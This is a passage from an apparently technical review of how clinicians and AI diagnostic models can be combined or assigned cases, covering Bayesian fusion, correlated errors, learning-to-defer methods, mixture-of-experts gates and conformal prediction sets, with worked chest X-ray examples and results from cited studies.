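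Two independent judges can also reach a conclusion that neither could reach alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes this for a very rare disease that doctors treat only above a certain probability. For example, if one patient in 1,000 has the disease and a yes from either judge has a likelihood ratio of 50, one yes raises the probability to about 5% and two raise it to 71%. Here the AI is more useful alongside the clinician than by itself.

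The rule also works for products that give only yes-or-no answers. The hospital replaces the missing probability with the frequency of the disease among patients who got that answer. The commercial product in the first section was correct in 19 of its 40 positive answers on pneumothorax, so a positive answer counts as 0.475. A negative answer counts as 2 in 900, or 0.002. If the product's answer is no and a radiologist with the error rates above says yes, the combined probability is about 0.07. But every negative answer counts as the same 0.002, whether the product's hidden score was 0.01 or 0.49.

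### The experiments of 2021

Kerrigan and colleagues tested their rule on everyday photographs, with answers from paid online workers. CIFAR-10H has 10,000 small images in ten categories. ImageNet-16H has images from 16 categories, distorted with four levels of noise. The table shows error rates in percent for some of the tests. "Labels only" is a version of the rule that uses the model's top answer without its probabilities.

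| Images and model | Human | Model | Labels only | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-164 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10H, DenseNet | 4.6 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet-16H, lowest noise, VGG-19 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet-16H, highest noise, VGG-19 | 39.8 | 22.1 | 21.9 | 19.6 |

The full rule beat both judges in every row, even the last, where the human made almost twice as many errors as the model. On CIFAR-10H, the labels-only version did no better than the more accurate judge, so all of the gain came from the model's probabilities. This is a reason to ask a vendor for scores and not just yes-or-no answers.

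Another experiment shows why calibration matters. The team made one model's probabilities more or less extreme without changing its top answers, so every version was equally accurate alone. The combination made about as many errors as the model alone when the model was very overconfident, and about as many as the human alone when it was very underconfident. Similarly, in the opacity example, if an overconfident model gave 0.97 instead of 0.87, the radiologist's "no" would only lower it to 0.86.

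Another way to combine the two judgements is logistic regression, which learns how much weight to give each input. It had slightly lower error rates than Bayes' rule in some tests but needed much more data. Bayes' rule with temperature scaling is a special case of logistic regression.

These results are good evidence that the rule works when the categories are about equally common and exactly one is correct, but weaker evidence that it works for rare findings on X-rays.

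### Counting the base rate twice

It is easy to count the base rate twice in this calculation. Suppose a hospital finds that when this radiologist reports a pneumothorax, the patient has one 45% of the time. It then converts this figure to odds and multiplies them by the model's odds. Both sets of odds already reflect how common pneumothorax is.

The 45% follows from a sensitivity of 0.71, a specificity of 0.98 and a prevalence of 2.2%. It corresponds to odds of 0.81. Multiplying these by the model's odds of 0.064 gives odds of 0.052, or a probability of 0.05. The radiologist's "yes" has lowered the probability from the model's 0.06 to 0.05, when it should have raised it to 0.69. In the faulty calculation, any probability below 50% counts as evidence against the disease, even one 20 times the base rate.

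The correction is to divide by the prior odds, meaning the odds of the disease before either judge has looked:

combined odds = model's odds × clinician's odds / prior odds

Here the prior odds are 0.023, and dividing by them restores the 2.27. The prior odds should come from the same cases as the clinician's 45%.

For a very common label, the error goes the other way. *Multi-disease Detection in Retinal Images Guided by Disease Causal Estimation*, by Xie, Chen and colleagues, describes a set of retinal images in which 1,014 of the 1,100 test images show leakage from blood vessels, so the prior odds are about 12 to 1. If a clinician's answers on this label were guesswork, the combination should leave the model's probability unchanged, but without the division by the prior odds, a model probability of 0.50 would become 0.92.

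Published formulas differ in whether they use the chance of the clinician's answer given the disease or the chance of the disease given the answer. The rule of Kerrigan and colleagues correctly uses the chance of the answer given the disease, so the base rate is counted only once, through the model. *PLACO* (2026), which covers teams of several humans and a model, starts from the same rule.

By contrast, the product rule in Zhao and colleagues' ActiveHAI does not divide by the prior. Two things probably protected their results from this omission. They trained the evaluator to make the final product accurate, so it could learn to leave out the base rate. They also used equal numbers of images for each diagnosis (200 per retinal grade and 600 per colon-slide category), and dividing by the prior changes nothing when all diagnoses are equally common. A hospital that applied the same formula to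 doctors' own stated probabilities for ordinary patients would have neither protection.

Keeping the base rate in the model's odds alone also makes it easier to move a system to a new hospital. If only the frequency of the disease differs, the hospital corrects those odds and can leave the clinician's likelihood ratios as they are.

### When both make the same mistakes

A clinician and a model reading the same X-ray may well make the same mistakes, which would violate the assumption of conditional independence. For example, both can mistake a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung or overlook a pneumothorax hidden behind a rib.

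We can work out the damage in an invented example of 1,000 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 1,000 without. The clinician has a sensitivity of 0.71 and the model 0.80, and both have a specificity of 0.98. In the "shared" columns, the clinician also misses three quarters of the cases that the model misses, and half of each judge's false alarms are on X-rays where the other also raises one.

| Who says yes | With disease, independent | With disease, shared | Without, independent | Without, shared | Likelihood ratio, independent | Likelihood ratio, shared |
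|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 568 | 660 | 0.4 | 10 | 1,420 | 66 |
| Clinician only | 142 | 50 | 19.6 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Model only | 232 | 140 | 19.6 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Neither | 58 | 150 | 960.4 | 970 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The rule is most overconfident when the judges agree, and these are also the cases a hospital is least likely to recheck. If 2% of patients have a pneumothorax and both judges say yes, assuming independence gives a probability of 97%, when the correct figure is 57%. Disagreements are less affected in this example because the effects of shared misses and shared false alarms partly cancel out. If the judges shared only their misses, a yes from the clinician alone would have a likelihood ratio of 2.6 instead of 7.

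In the extreme case, the clinician adds no information. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, consider a model that extracts everything an image can reveal, paired with a human who sees only that image. The correct probability is then the model's own. They prove that the Bayes rule still changes this probability if the human is better than chance, because it counts the same visual evidence twice.

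A rough way to allow for overlap is to raise the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 assumes that the clinician's evidence is entirely new, while a power of 0 assumes that the model's score already contains all of it. A power of 0.5 halves the weight of the evidence on the logit scale. For pneumothorax, this lowers the likelihood ratio from 35.5 to 6.0 and the combined probability from 0.69 to 0.28.

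| Power | Pneumothorax, clinician yes | Airspace opacity, clinician no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.87 |

At a cut-off of 0.5, any power below about 0.77 reverses the decision on pneumothorax. The opacity decision stays the same throughout. A builder can use such a table to see which decisions depend on the independence assumption. The table can't show which power is right, and the previous table suggests that one power won't suit agreements and disagreements equally well.

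A more direct check is to split past cases by the model's score and compare the clinician's sensitivity and specificity at low and high scores. If they are about the same in both groups, the assumption is reasonable. If the clinician's sensitivity is much lower when the score is low, the clinician and the model tend to miss the same cases. This check requires a lot of data for rare labels, since a good model gives few diseased patients a low score.

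Kerrigan and colleagues tested the assumption on their photographs using conditional mutual information, which is 0 if the human's and the model's answers are unrelated once the truth is taken into account. It was 0.03 to 0.04 on CIFAR-10H. On ImageNet-16H, it was about 0.12 at the lowest noise and 0.31 to 0.36 at the highest, so the judges shared more errors on harder images. At the highest noise, the combined probabilities of the VGG-19 model and the human had a calibration error of 8.5 points, worse than the model's own 7.3. Recalibrating the combined probabilities reduced the error to 4.5. Recalibration takes little effort and seems worth doing whenever the judges see the same evidence.

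The clinician's knowledge beyond the image also matters. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on HAM10000, a set of skin lesion images, using other trained models in place of the human. The combination worked best with the best-calibrated version of the image model when the simulated human knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position. Accuracy was highest with the worst-calibrated version when the simulated human was the same network as the model and saw the same image. On ImageNet-16H, which has real human answers, the best-calibrated version never gave the best combination either.

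Calibration can still help. Kerrigan and colleagues found that calibrated probabilities worked better than raw ones in most of their tests. But a calibrated model doesn't guarantee that the combined probabilities are calibrated. The independence assumption is more plausible when the radiologist knows the patient's history, such as a recent fall from a ladder, than when they read the image without it.

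Like the formula, people, including radiologists, can mistakenly treat the AI's output as independent evidence. In the theoretical model of Amin and colleagues, whether the AI helps depends on how much of its information the human already has. With little overlap, the AI always helps. With moderate overlap, a strong AI helps but a weak one makes decisions worse. With high overlap, it is always best for either the human or the AI to decide alone.

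### Modelling correlated errors

Instead of assuming independence, one can estimate the correlation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, do this with a model of how the two judges produce their answers:

1. For each possible label, the human and the machine each have a hidden score. The two scores come from a bivariate normal distribution, which is a pair of bell curves with a correlation ρ between them.
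2. The average score is higher for the correct label than for the others. The size of this gap, relative to the spread of the scores, determines how good the judge is.
3. The machine's scores become its probabilities for all the labels.
4. The human's scores stay hidden. They produce one answer, usually the label with the highest score, and a confidence rating of low, medium or high.

A sampling algorithm then infers the correlation ρ and the likely true label from the observed answers. If ρ is high, two confident answers that agree are weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent.

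The team applied this to 4,800 noisy photographs (the ImageNet-16H images), 28,997 answers from 145 people, and five image-recognition networks. In the main analysis, the correlation was about 0.4 between a human and a machine, 0.7 between two humans, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. The errors of a human and a machine therefore differed more than those of two judges of the same kind.

The theory also gives a formula for how good a pair is. Write d for the skill of each judge, that is, how far the correct label stands out in their scores. The skill r of the human–machine pair then satisfies:

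r² = (d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ d_H d_M) / (1 − ρ²)

If both judges have a skill of 1, their combined skill is 1.41 with no correlation, 1.20 at a correlation of 0.4, and 1.08 at 0.7.

Steyvers and colleagues say that a human-machine pair shows complementarity if it beats both a pair of humans and a pair of machines, which is stricter than beating the clinician alone and the model alone. They found complementarity only when the human and the machine were about equally accurate. They mapped this region using correlations of 0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for humans and 0.71 for machines. At those values, the formula requires a weaker human to have at least 72% of the machine's skill, and a weaker machine to have at least 79% of the human's.

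By the looser standard, the pair is never worse than its better member, and it is only equal when the weaker judge's relative skill equals the correlation ρ. For example, a human with half the machine's skill adds nothing at a correlation of 0.5 but adds something at 0.3. This comparison is more relevant for a hospital that already has one radiologist and one model.

Confidence ratings also improved the combination's accuracy. At the highest noise level, it classified 74.8% of images correctly with all the available information, 73.8% without the human's confidence ratings, and 70.1% without the machine's probabilities. Rating confidence as "low", "medium" or "high" is much less work for a clinician than giving a probability, but it adds a step for every label.

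The formula's optimism depends on knowing how good both judges are. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what happens if the quality of the AI is uncertain, as it is when a hospital has just installed a new version. They look for a way of using the AI that is guaranteed not to make the human's estimates worse, whatever the AI's true quality within a plausible range. Their mathematical model has normally distributed errors and judges estimates by squared error. If the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors are not positively correlated with the human's, such a method always exists. Otherwise it exists only if:

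largest plausible covariance of the errors < smallest plausible covariance of the AI with the truth × share of the human's variation that is noise

For example, if the AI's covariance with the truth is at least 0.4 and half of the variation in the clinician's estimates is noise, the covariance of the errors must be below 0.2. For a better clinician, with 20% noise, it must be below 0.08. So when the hospital doesn't know how good the AI is, the limit on shared errors is stricter for better clinicians.

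In their data, people's and language models' errors on forecasting and social science questions were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. Each hospital would have to measure whether its own clinicians and imaging models share as many errors.

### Whole combinations of diseases

Running the rule once per label also can't account for how a clinician confuses one label with another. Some radiologists may tend to report a single pale patch as both an opacity and a nodule. Their "yes" for a nodule should count for less when they have also reported an opacity, but separate two-by-two tables can't represent this.

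In *Bridging Expertise and Data*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply Bayes' rule to whole combinations of labels instead. Four labels give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, from "nothing" to "all four". The method first turns the model's separate probabilities into a probability for each combination, for instance by multiplying them. In the X-ray example, "opacity only" gets 0.92 × 0.94 × 0.87 × 0.76, or 0.57, and "opacity and nodule" gets 0.18. The method then multiplies each combination's probability by the chance that the expert would give the observed answers if that combination were true, which comes from a joint confusion matrix. Finally, it rescales the results so they sum to 1.

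Suppose the radiologist reports only an opacity and a nodule. The table below uses invented probabilities of that report and leaves out combinations that include a fracture or pneumothorax.

| True combination | Model | Chance of this report | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity only | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Opacity and nodule | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Nodule only | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

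The probability of a nodule is now 0.57, compared with 0.66 from the single-label rule. The difference comes from the 12% of "opacity only" patients for whom this radiologist also reports a nodule. If the radiologist's errors on one label did not depend on the other labels, the joint matrix would give exactly the same results as four separate tables, but with many more entries to estimate.

That price is the size of the matrix:

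| Labels | Combinations | Cells in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 6 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 9 | 512 | 262,144 |
| 14 | 16,384 | about 268 million |

*Bridging Expertise and Data* reports tests on Xie and colleagues' retinal images, which have six labels, and on two chest X-ray sets with four and nine labels. The retinal set has 3,789 training images, fewer than one per cell. In *CentaurMD*, Zhang and colleagues also criticise methods based on label combinations, because the data are sparse and the computation grows exponentially with the number of labels.

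To fill the gaps, *Bridging Expertise and Data* uses Dirichlet smoothing, the same idea as the imaginary cases in the previous section. For each true combination, it adds a number γ to the count of correct answers and a number β to the count of each possible wrong answer. More labels mean more possible wrong answers, so the small additions add up. For a combination the expert has never seen, γ = 10 and β = 0.1 give an estimated chance of an exactly right answer of 87% with four labels, 61% with six, and 16% with nine, so the settings have to change with the number of labels. The smoothing also treats all wrong answers as equally likely, whether the expert overlooks one small nodule or gets every label wrong. A starting guess built from the separate two-by-two tables would be more realistic.

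The fusion formula multiplies what the paper calls the human and AI "posteriors" without dividing by the prior. If the human term comes directly from the confusion matrix, it is a likelihood, and the formula is correct despite the name. If it is a posterior, the formula counts the base rate twice, which matters because some combinations are far more common than others. The paper doesn't specify which it is, so anyone who builds the system should use the confusion-matrix values directly for the human term.

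The other new part is an "expert-guided causal matrix", which changes the AI model before fusion. It is a K × K table (K is the number of labels) of how strongly each disease influences each other disease. The original retinal model of Xie and colleagues learned such a table from the images alone and used it to adjust the features for each disease. The newer method builds a second table by using a small network to merge three inputs: how often experts report two diseases together, how much one reported disease reveals about another, and information about causes from medical sources. Training starts from this expert table and adds a penalty proportional to the squared differences between it and the model's own table. Only the medical sources contain information about the direction of cause and effect, so the name "causal" is too strong for the other two inputs.

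The main result is subset accuracy, the share of images on which every label is right. These are the figures in percent for one of the two AI models tested:

| Method | Retinal, 6 labels | Chest, 9 labels | Chest, 4 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 34 | 3 | 67 |
| With expert-guided causal matrix | 36 | 32 | 69 |
| With fusion | 76 | 71 | 83 |
| With both | 80 | 73 | 90 |

Fusion raises subset accuracy on the retinal images from 34% to 76%, and adding the causal matrix raises it to 80%. Hamming loss, the share of all label decisions that are wrong, falls from 17.3% to 8.8% and then to 7.8%. The causal matrix alone makes little difference except on the nine-label chest set, where it raises subset accuracy from 3% to 32%. That gain may mostly reflect the base model's unusually poor starting point, since the second AI model reached 30% without any expert guidance.

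The table in the paper has no row for the clinician alone, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from fusion. Reaching 76% on the retinal images would be remarkable if the ophthalmologist alone was right on 40% of them, but if the ophthalmologist was right on 78%, fusion made things worse. The source of the reference standard makes this harder to judge. Two junior ophthalmologists labelled the retinal images, and a senior one settled their disagreements. If the expert answers used for fusion came from one of those two juniors, they would match the reference standard whenever the juniors had agreed, even if both were wrong.

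## Letting either the clinician or the model decide each diagnosis

Deferral assigns each case or label to either the clinician or the model, whichever has the lower expected loss. This loss accounts for likely mistakes and, for the clinician, time. Unlike fusion, deferral doesn't need the clinician's answer on every label.

### The loss and the ideal rule

For one label, let r be 1 if the rule defers to the clinician and 0 if the model answers. The loss for one patient is:

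loss = (1 − r) × [model wrong] + r × ([clinician wrong] + c)

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. The number c is the weight given to the clinician's time, measured in errors per answer. With c = 0.02, the hospital is willing to have the clinician give 50 answers to avoid one error.

The rule with the lowest average loss compares the judges' expected losses for each patient:

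defer if P(clinician wrong | image) + c < P(model wrong | image)

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives this rule without any fees. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) adds a fee for each expert, so the case goes to whoever has the lowest expected error plus fee.

If the model is calibrated and gives a probability p, its chance of being wrong is p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The clinician hasn't answered yet, so the rule has to predict their chance of being wrong. A simple estimate uses the confusion matrix and assumes conditional independence:

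P(clinician wrong) = p × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Here is the result for the four-label X-ray, with the same sensitivities and assumed specificities as in the previous section:

| Label | Model's probability | Model wrong | Radiologist wrong | Errors saved by deferring | Who decides if c = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.08 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.015 | model |
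| Pneumothorax | 0.06 | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.024 | radiologist |
| Airspace opacity | 0.87 | 0.130 | 0.161 | −0.031 | model |
| Nodule or mass | 0.24 | 0.240 | 0.167 | 0.073 | radiologist |

The rule divides the X-ray's diagnoses between the model, which reports an opacity and no fracture, and the radiologist, who reports a nodule and no pneumothorax. If there were no penalty for using the radiologist's time (c = 0), the radiologist would also decide whether there is a fracture. With c = 0.03, the radiologist would decide only whether there is a nodule.

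A simpler rule calls the clinician whenever the model is uncertain. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in a system that combines language models with specialist medical models. The system calls a clinician when an uncertainty score passes a threshold, without estimating how accurate the clinician is. On the example X-ray, such a rule would send the opacity to the radiologist before the pneumothorax, because the model's 0.87 for the opacity is less certain than its 0.06 for the pneumothorax. But the radiologist is more likely than the model to be wrong about the opacity.

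The loss above weights a missed pneumothorax and a false alarm equally. If a miss counts ten times as much, the expected loss on pneumothorax is 0.60 for the model and 0.19 for the radiologist, so deferring to the radiologist reduces it by 0.41 instead of 0.024. A hospital should choose these weights before it trains a deferral rule.

### How to train the rule

Classifiers that can abstain from making a prediction are much older than deferral. In *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, Mao (2025) traces them to C. K. Chow's work of 1957 and 1970 on abstaining when confidence is too low. Mao treats abstention as a special case of deferral, with one expert and a constant cost.

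Training a deferral rule directly is hard because the loss changes only when a decision flips. Small adjustments to a neural network usually have no effect on it, so the training algorithm can't tell which way to go. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced it with a smooth substitute that needs only a sample of the expert's past decisions. They add "defer" to the list of possible answers. For a single label, the network would give three probabilities that sum to 1, for "present", "absent" and "defer". The training loss is:

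−log(probability of the true answer) − [clinician right] × log(probability of "defer")

The second part raises the probability of "defer" only on cases that the clinician got right. In use, the system chooses the option with the highest probability. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their loss is consistent, meaning that minimising it leads to the ideal rule given unlimited data and a flexible enough network.

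*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) found that the network's probability of "defer" can imply that the clinician has more than a 100% chance of being right. If the clinician's true chance is a, the ideal probability of "defer" is a / (1 + a), which is never more than 0.5. Dividing this probability by one minus itself recovers a. But nothing in training keeps the network's output below 0.5, and an output of 0.6 would imply a 150% chance. In a test on everyday photographs with a simulated expert, the implied chance was above 100% for 39.4% of the images.

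Their remedy is to train a separate yes-or-no output for each class and another for whether the expert is right. The calibration error in the estimated chance that the expert is right was 3.0 points, compared with 7.6 for the older method with its impossible values capped at 100%. Accuracy was no lower. Valid probabilities matter if a hospital wants to change c later or find out why the system kept a case.

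### Why more experts can make the classifier worse

Adding more clinicians to choose from cannot make the ideal rule worse, because it never has to defer to them. However, *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual training method, which has one "defer" option per expert, can make both the classifier and the whole system less accurate as the number of experts grows.

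This happens because the diagnoses and the experts share one set of probabilities. Suppose a patient has a 0.7 chance of having a disease and a 0.3 chance of not having it, so "present" leads "absent" by 0.4. The training loss in effect divides both probabilities by 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. If every expert is right 80% of the time, the lead shrinks to 0.22 with one expert, 0.10 with four and 0.05 with eight. "Present" is still ahead, but a network trained on limited data will confuse the two more easily.

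Their remedy, PiCCE (Pick the Confident and Correct Expert), counts only one expert in each training case, the one with the highest current score from the network among those who were right. The divisor then can't exceed 2, so the lead in the example never falls below 0.20.

The table shows system error in percent for the smallest and largest groups of experts.

| Images and experts | Usual loss | PiCCE |
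|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, 4 → 20 simulated experts | 42.7 → 48.0 | 42.1 → 41.3 |
| MiceBone (mouse bone images), 2 → 8 real annotators | 15.2 → 16.7 | 15.2 → 13.4 |
| Chaoyang (colon tissue slides), 2 → 8 real annotators | 1.3 → 3.4 | 1.2 → 2.0 |

On the colon slides, PiCCE reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. A hospital that buys a finished model can avoid the problem by training only the rule that assigns cases and leaving the classifier unchanged.

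Other recent work addresses practical problems with using several experts. Training normally needs every expert's answer on the same cases, which is expensive. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces this to at most one expert's answer per training case, with accuracy close to that of full training. Montreuil et al. (2026), in *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?*, let the number of experts consulted vary with the difficulty of the case and the cost of asking. A trained rule may also need substantial retraining when staff change. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, propose a method that doesn't require training a rule. The model lists the diagnoses it can't rule out, and the case goes to the expert who is best at telling them apart.

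### Deferral with several diagnoses per patient

Nearly all of this theory assumes that each case has exactly one correct answer. The obvious way to extend it to chest X-rays is to treat each label as a separate yes-or-no problem, as in the worked example. Nguyen and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Reliable Multilabel Classification*, took a step in this direction with partial abstention, where a model predicts only the labels for which its confidence is high enough. They did not model who would decide the remaining labels.

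Mou and colleagues trained a network with one "defer" output for each of the 14 findings in CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. They were interested in clinicians whose accuracy changes during the day, and cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. They simulated a radiologist who tires over each workday and partly recovers after the midday break.

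Ordinary deferral, which ignores the time of day, reached an average AUROC of 0.792. Adding a separate "defer" output for each part of the day raised it to 0.837. For fracture, AUROC rose from 0.736 to 0.809. A more elaborate network that also tracked the radiologist's recent mistakes did no better (0.836). The team exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to compare, so real gains would probably be smaller. Real fatigue may also be less regular, which would make recent mistakes more useful. But the system can record those mistakes only on the labels it defers, so if it rarely defers, it can't detect that the radiologist has recovered.

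In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used real radiologists' answers from Collab-CXR, which has 324 X-rays. The radiologists had read different sets of images, so the team pooled their answers into one composite reader. The team also added a third option, in which the radiologist decides after seeing the AI's output. The table gives accuracy per label in percent.

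| Dataset | AI | Radiologist | Radiologist with AI | Deferral, two options | Deferral, three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0 | 91.9 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 97.5 |
| CheXpert | 91.0 | 90.2 | 90.1 | 95.0 | 98.8 |
| VinDr-CXR | 93.3 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 95.3 | 96.9 |

Only the first row uses real answers throughout. For the other two datasets, the team simulated the AI and the radiologist with AI.

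The jump to 97.5% is hard to explain. The rule reached the same accuracy when its only input was the name of the finding, which means it made the same choice for a given finding on every X-ray. Adding the third option, radiologists with AI, could gain more than five points this way only if they were far better than both alternatives on some findings and far worse on others, since the averages are almost equal. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two-option version failed because it overfitted, but a list of 14 choices, one per finding, leaves little room for overfitting. The result needs repeating on more images before a hospital relies on it. A more dependable lesson may be that simple methods are good enough, since a small network trained to predict whether each option would be right reached 97.5%, against 94.4% for one trained with a formal deferral loss.

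Separate decisions can also contradict each other. The model might rule out "lung opacity" while the radiologist, deciding a different label, reports "consolidation", which is a kind of opacity. Strong, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Learning to Defer for Medical Imaging*, study deferral for findings arranged in such a hierarchy and question whether each label should be deferred independently. *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning* (2024) covers cases that involve several tasks, with tests on object detection and health records.

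### Mixture-of-experts teams

A mixture of experts can also pick one judge per case. Liang, Liu and colleagues trace this design to Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton (1991) in *A Complementarity-Enhanced Mixture of Human-AI Teams for Decision-Making*. In the original design, all the experts are neural networks, and a gating network decides which of them should learn from each example. When some of the experts are people, training can't change how good they are. It also can't improve the gate by the usual method, because a person's answer has no gradient.

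*Forming Effective Human-AI Teams* (Hemmer et al., 2022) avoids this problem by using a weighted sum of all the members' answers as the team's answer during training, which gives the gate a usable signal. After training, the member with the largest weight decides alone.

This mismatch can hide mistakes during training. Suppose a patient has an opacity, the model gives it a probability of 0.1, and two radiologists say yes. The gate gives the model a weight of 0.40 and the radiologists 0.35 and 0.25. The average is 0.04 + 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.64, so training treats the case as mostly correct. In use, the model decides because it has the largest weight, and the answer is no. Liu and colleagues note that later work proved this method inconsistent, meaning that even unlimited data wouldn't guarantee that it learns the ideal rule.

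CE-MoHAIT, the 2025 system of Liang and colleagues, picks one member in training as well as in use. It trains the gate directly on who was right, with these targets for each case:

- for each human expert, 1 if that expert was right and 0 if not
- for the model, 1 if every human expert was wrong and 0 otherwise

The classifier learns only from the cases that the gate gives it, which pushes it to specialise in what the humans miss.

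The model's target is 0 whenever any clinician was right, even if the model was right too, so the gate can choose clinicians over a more accurate model. Suppose two clinicians are each right 90% of the time, a model is right 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and nothing in the images shows who will be wrong. The ideal rule would always use the model. But both clinicians are wrong in only 1% of cases, so the gate would learn a score of about 0.01 for the model and 0.90 for each clinician, and would always choose a clinician.

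Liang and colleagues tested the system on three datasets. CIFAR-100 has 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes, and they simulated experts who know only some of the classes. Chaoyang has 6,160 images of colon tissue, with labels from three pathologists. Two of the pathologists formed the team and the third served as the reference standard, so "accuracy" on this dataset means agreement with the third pathologist. The third dataset has 4,374 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with annotations from 22 radiologists. These X-rays can show several findings, but Liang and colleagues used only airspace opacity, which was present in about half of them. They formed four pairs of radiologists who had read many of the same images.

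The table shows accuracy in percent for teams with two humans.

| Dataset | Model alone | Gate picks one of two humans | Hemmer's method | CE-MoHAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, experts know about 25 classes | 78.5 | 40.0 | 58.0 | 80.3 |
| CIFAR-100, about 50 classes | 78.5 | 65.9 | 69.5 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-100, about 75 classes | 78.5 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 94.6 |
| Chaoyang | 78.2 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 91.1 |
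| NIH, first pair | 84.7 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 91.5 |
| NIH, second pair | 84.6 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| NIH, third pair | 83.1 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.4 |
| NIH, fourth pair | 83.6 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 91.6 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 20% comes from the photographs with weak simulated experts, where Hemmer's method did far worse than the model alone. On the chest X-rays, most of the benefit came from choosing the right radiologist. Adding the model to two radiologists raised accuracy by at most 0.5 points, which is within the margin of error. These results are weak evidence for using such a gate with one clinician and one model, and no evidence about using it for several labels at once. For rare labels, the clinicians' correct "no" answers would also leave the model with very few cases to learn from.

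### Narrowing the options for the clinician

In a middle course between deferral and fusion, the model rules out some answers and the clinician chooses among the rest. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, describe how to build the shortlist, called a prediction set, so that it contains the true answer with a chosen probability such as 90%:

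1. Take some cases with known answers that played no part in training, say 99 of them.
2. For each case, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
3. Sort these values and find the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

The method doesn't require a calibrated model, but new patients must resemble the 99. The 90% is an average over all patients. In up to 10% of cases, the shortlist omits the true diagnosis. A clinician who must choose from the shortlist will then be wrong, so it helps only if it prevents more mistakes than it causes.

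Paat and Shen also use the set to choose experts. They drop experts whose initial answer is outside the set, then use confusion matrices to decide which of the remaining experts' answers to use. In simulations with people's real answers about everyday photographs, this did better than using a random group of experts. Each task had many categories and one right answer.

A yes-or-no label has only two possible answers, so the set contains "present", "absent" or both. If it contains one answer, the model has decided, and if it contains both, the clinician decides without help. The method therefore defers to the clinician based only on the model's uncertainty.

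The guarantee is also weak for rare labels, since always answering "absent" already gives more than 90% coverage. A hospital should instead require 90% coverage among patients with the disease. With only 15 such patients, this means setting the cut-off at the lowest probability the model gave any of them. If each of 14 labels has 90% coverage and the errors are independent, all 14 sets contain the truth for only 23% of patients.

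### Limits on workload

A hospital can limit the clinicians' work by raising c until the number of deferred labels fits the time available. It can also set the limit directly and first defer the labels where deferral is expected to help most. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues build such a limit into the training of a method that can either defer to particular experts or combine their answers with the model's.

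But deferring fewer labels doesn't necessarily save much time. Sun and colleagues' best rule deferred 38% of decisions, or about five of the 14 findings on an average X-ray. If the deferred decisions were spread at random, only about one X-ray in 850 would need no radiologist. The radiologist would still have to open almost every image, and could probably check the other findings quickly once it was open.

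It therefore seems better to apply most of the penalty for using the radiologist's time once per X-ray. In the four-label example, deferring fracture, pneumothorax and nodule would save 0.015 + 0.024 + 0.073 = 0.112 errors. If the penalty for opening the X-ray is less than 0.112, the radiologist should answer all three, and otherwise the model should handle the whole image. This rule gives up some accuracy on single labels but saves time by leaving some X-rays entirely to the model.

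Mou and colleagues also warn that records of a clinician's accuracy over the day could be used to monitor staff. They recommend using the records only for deferral.

### Differences between groups of patients

Deferral can work badly for one group of patients even when its overall results look good. In the example, the rule left the fracture label to the model because the predicted probability was 0.08. Suppose that 20% of older patients with this score have a fracture. Deferring would then save 0.068 errors per patient instead of 0.015, well above the 0.02 needed to justify it. The rule would still leave the label to the model for these patients, because it uses the predicted probability of 0.08, which is too low for this group.

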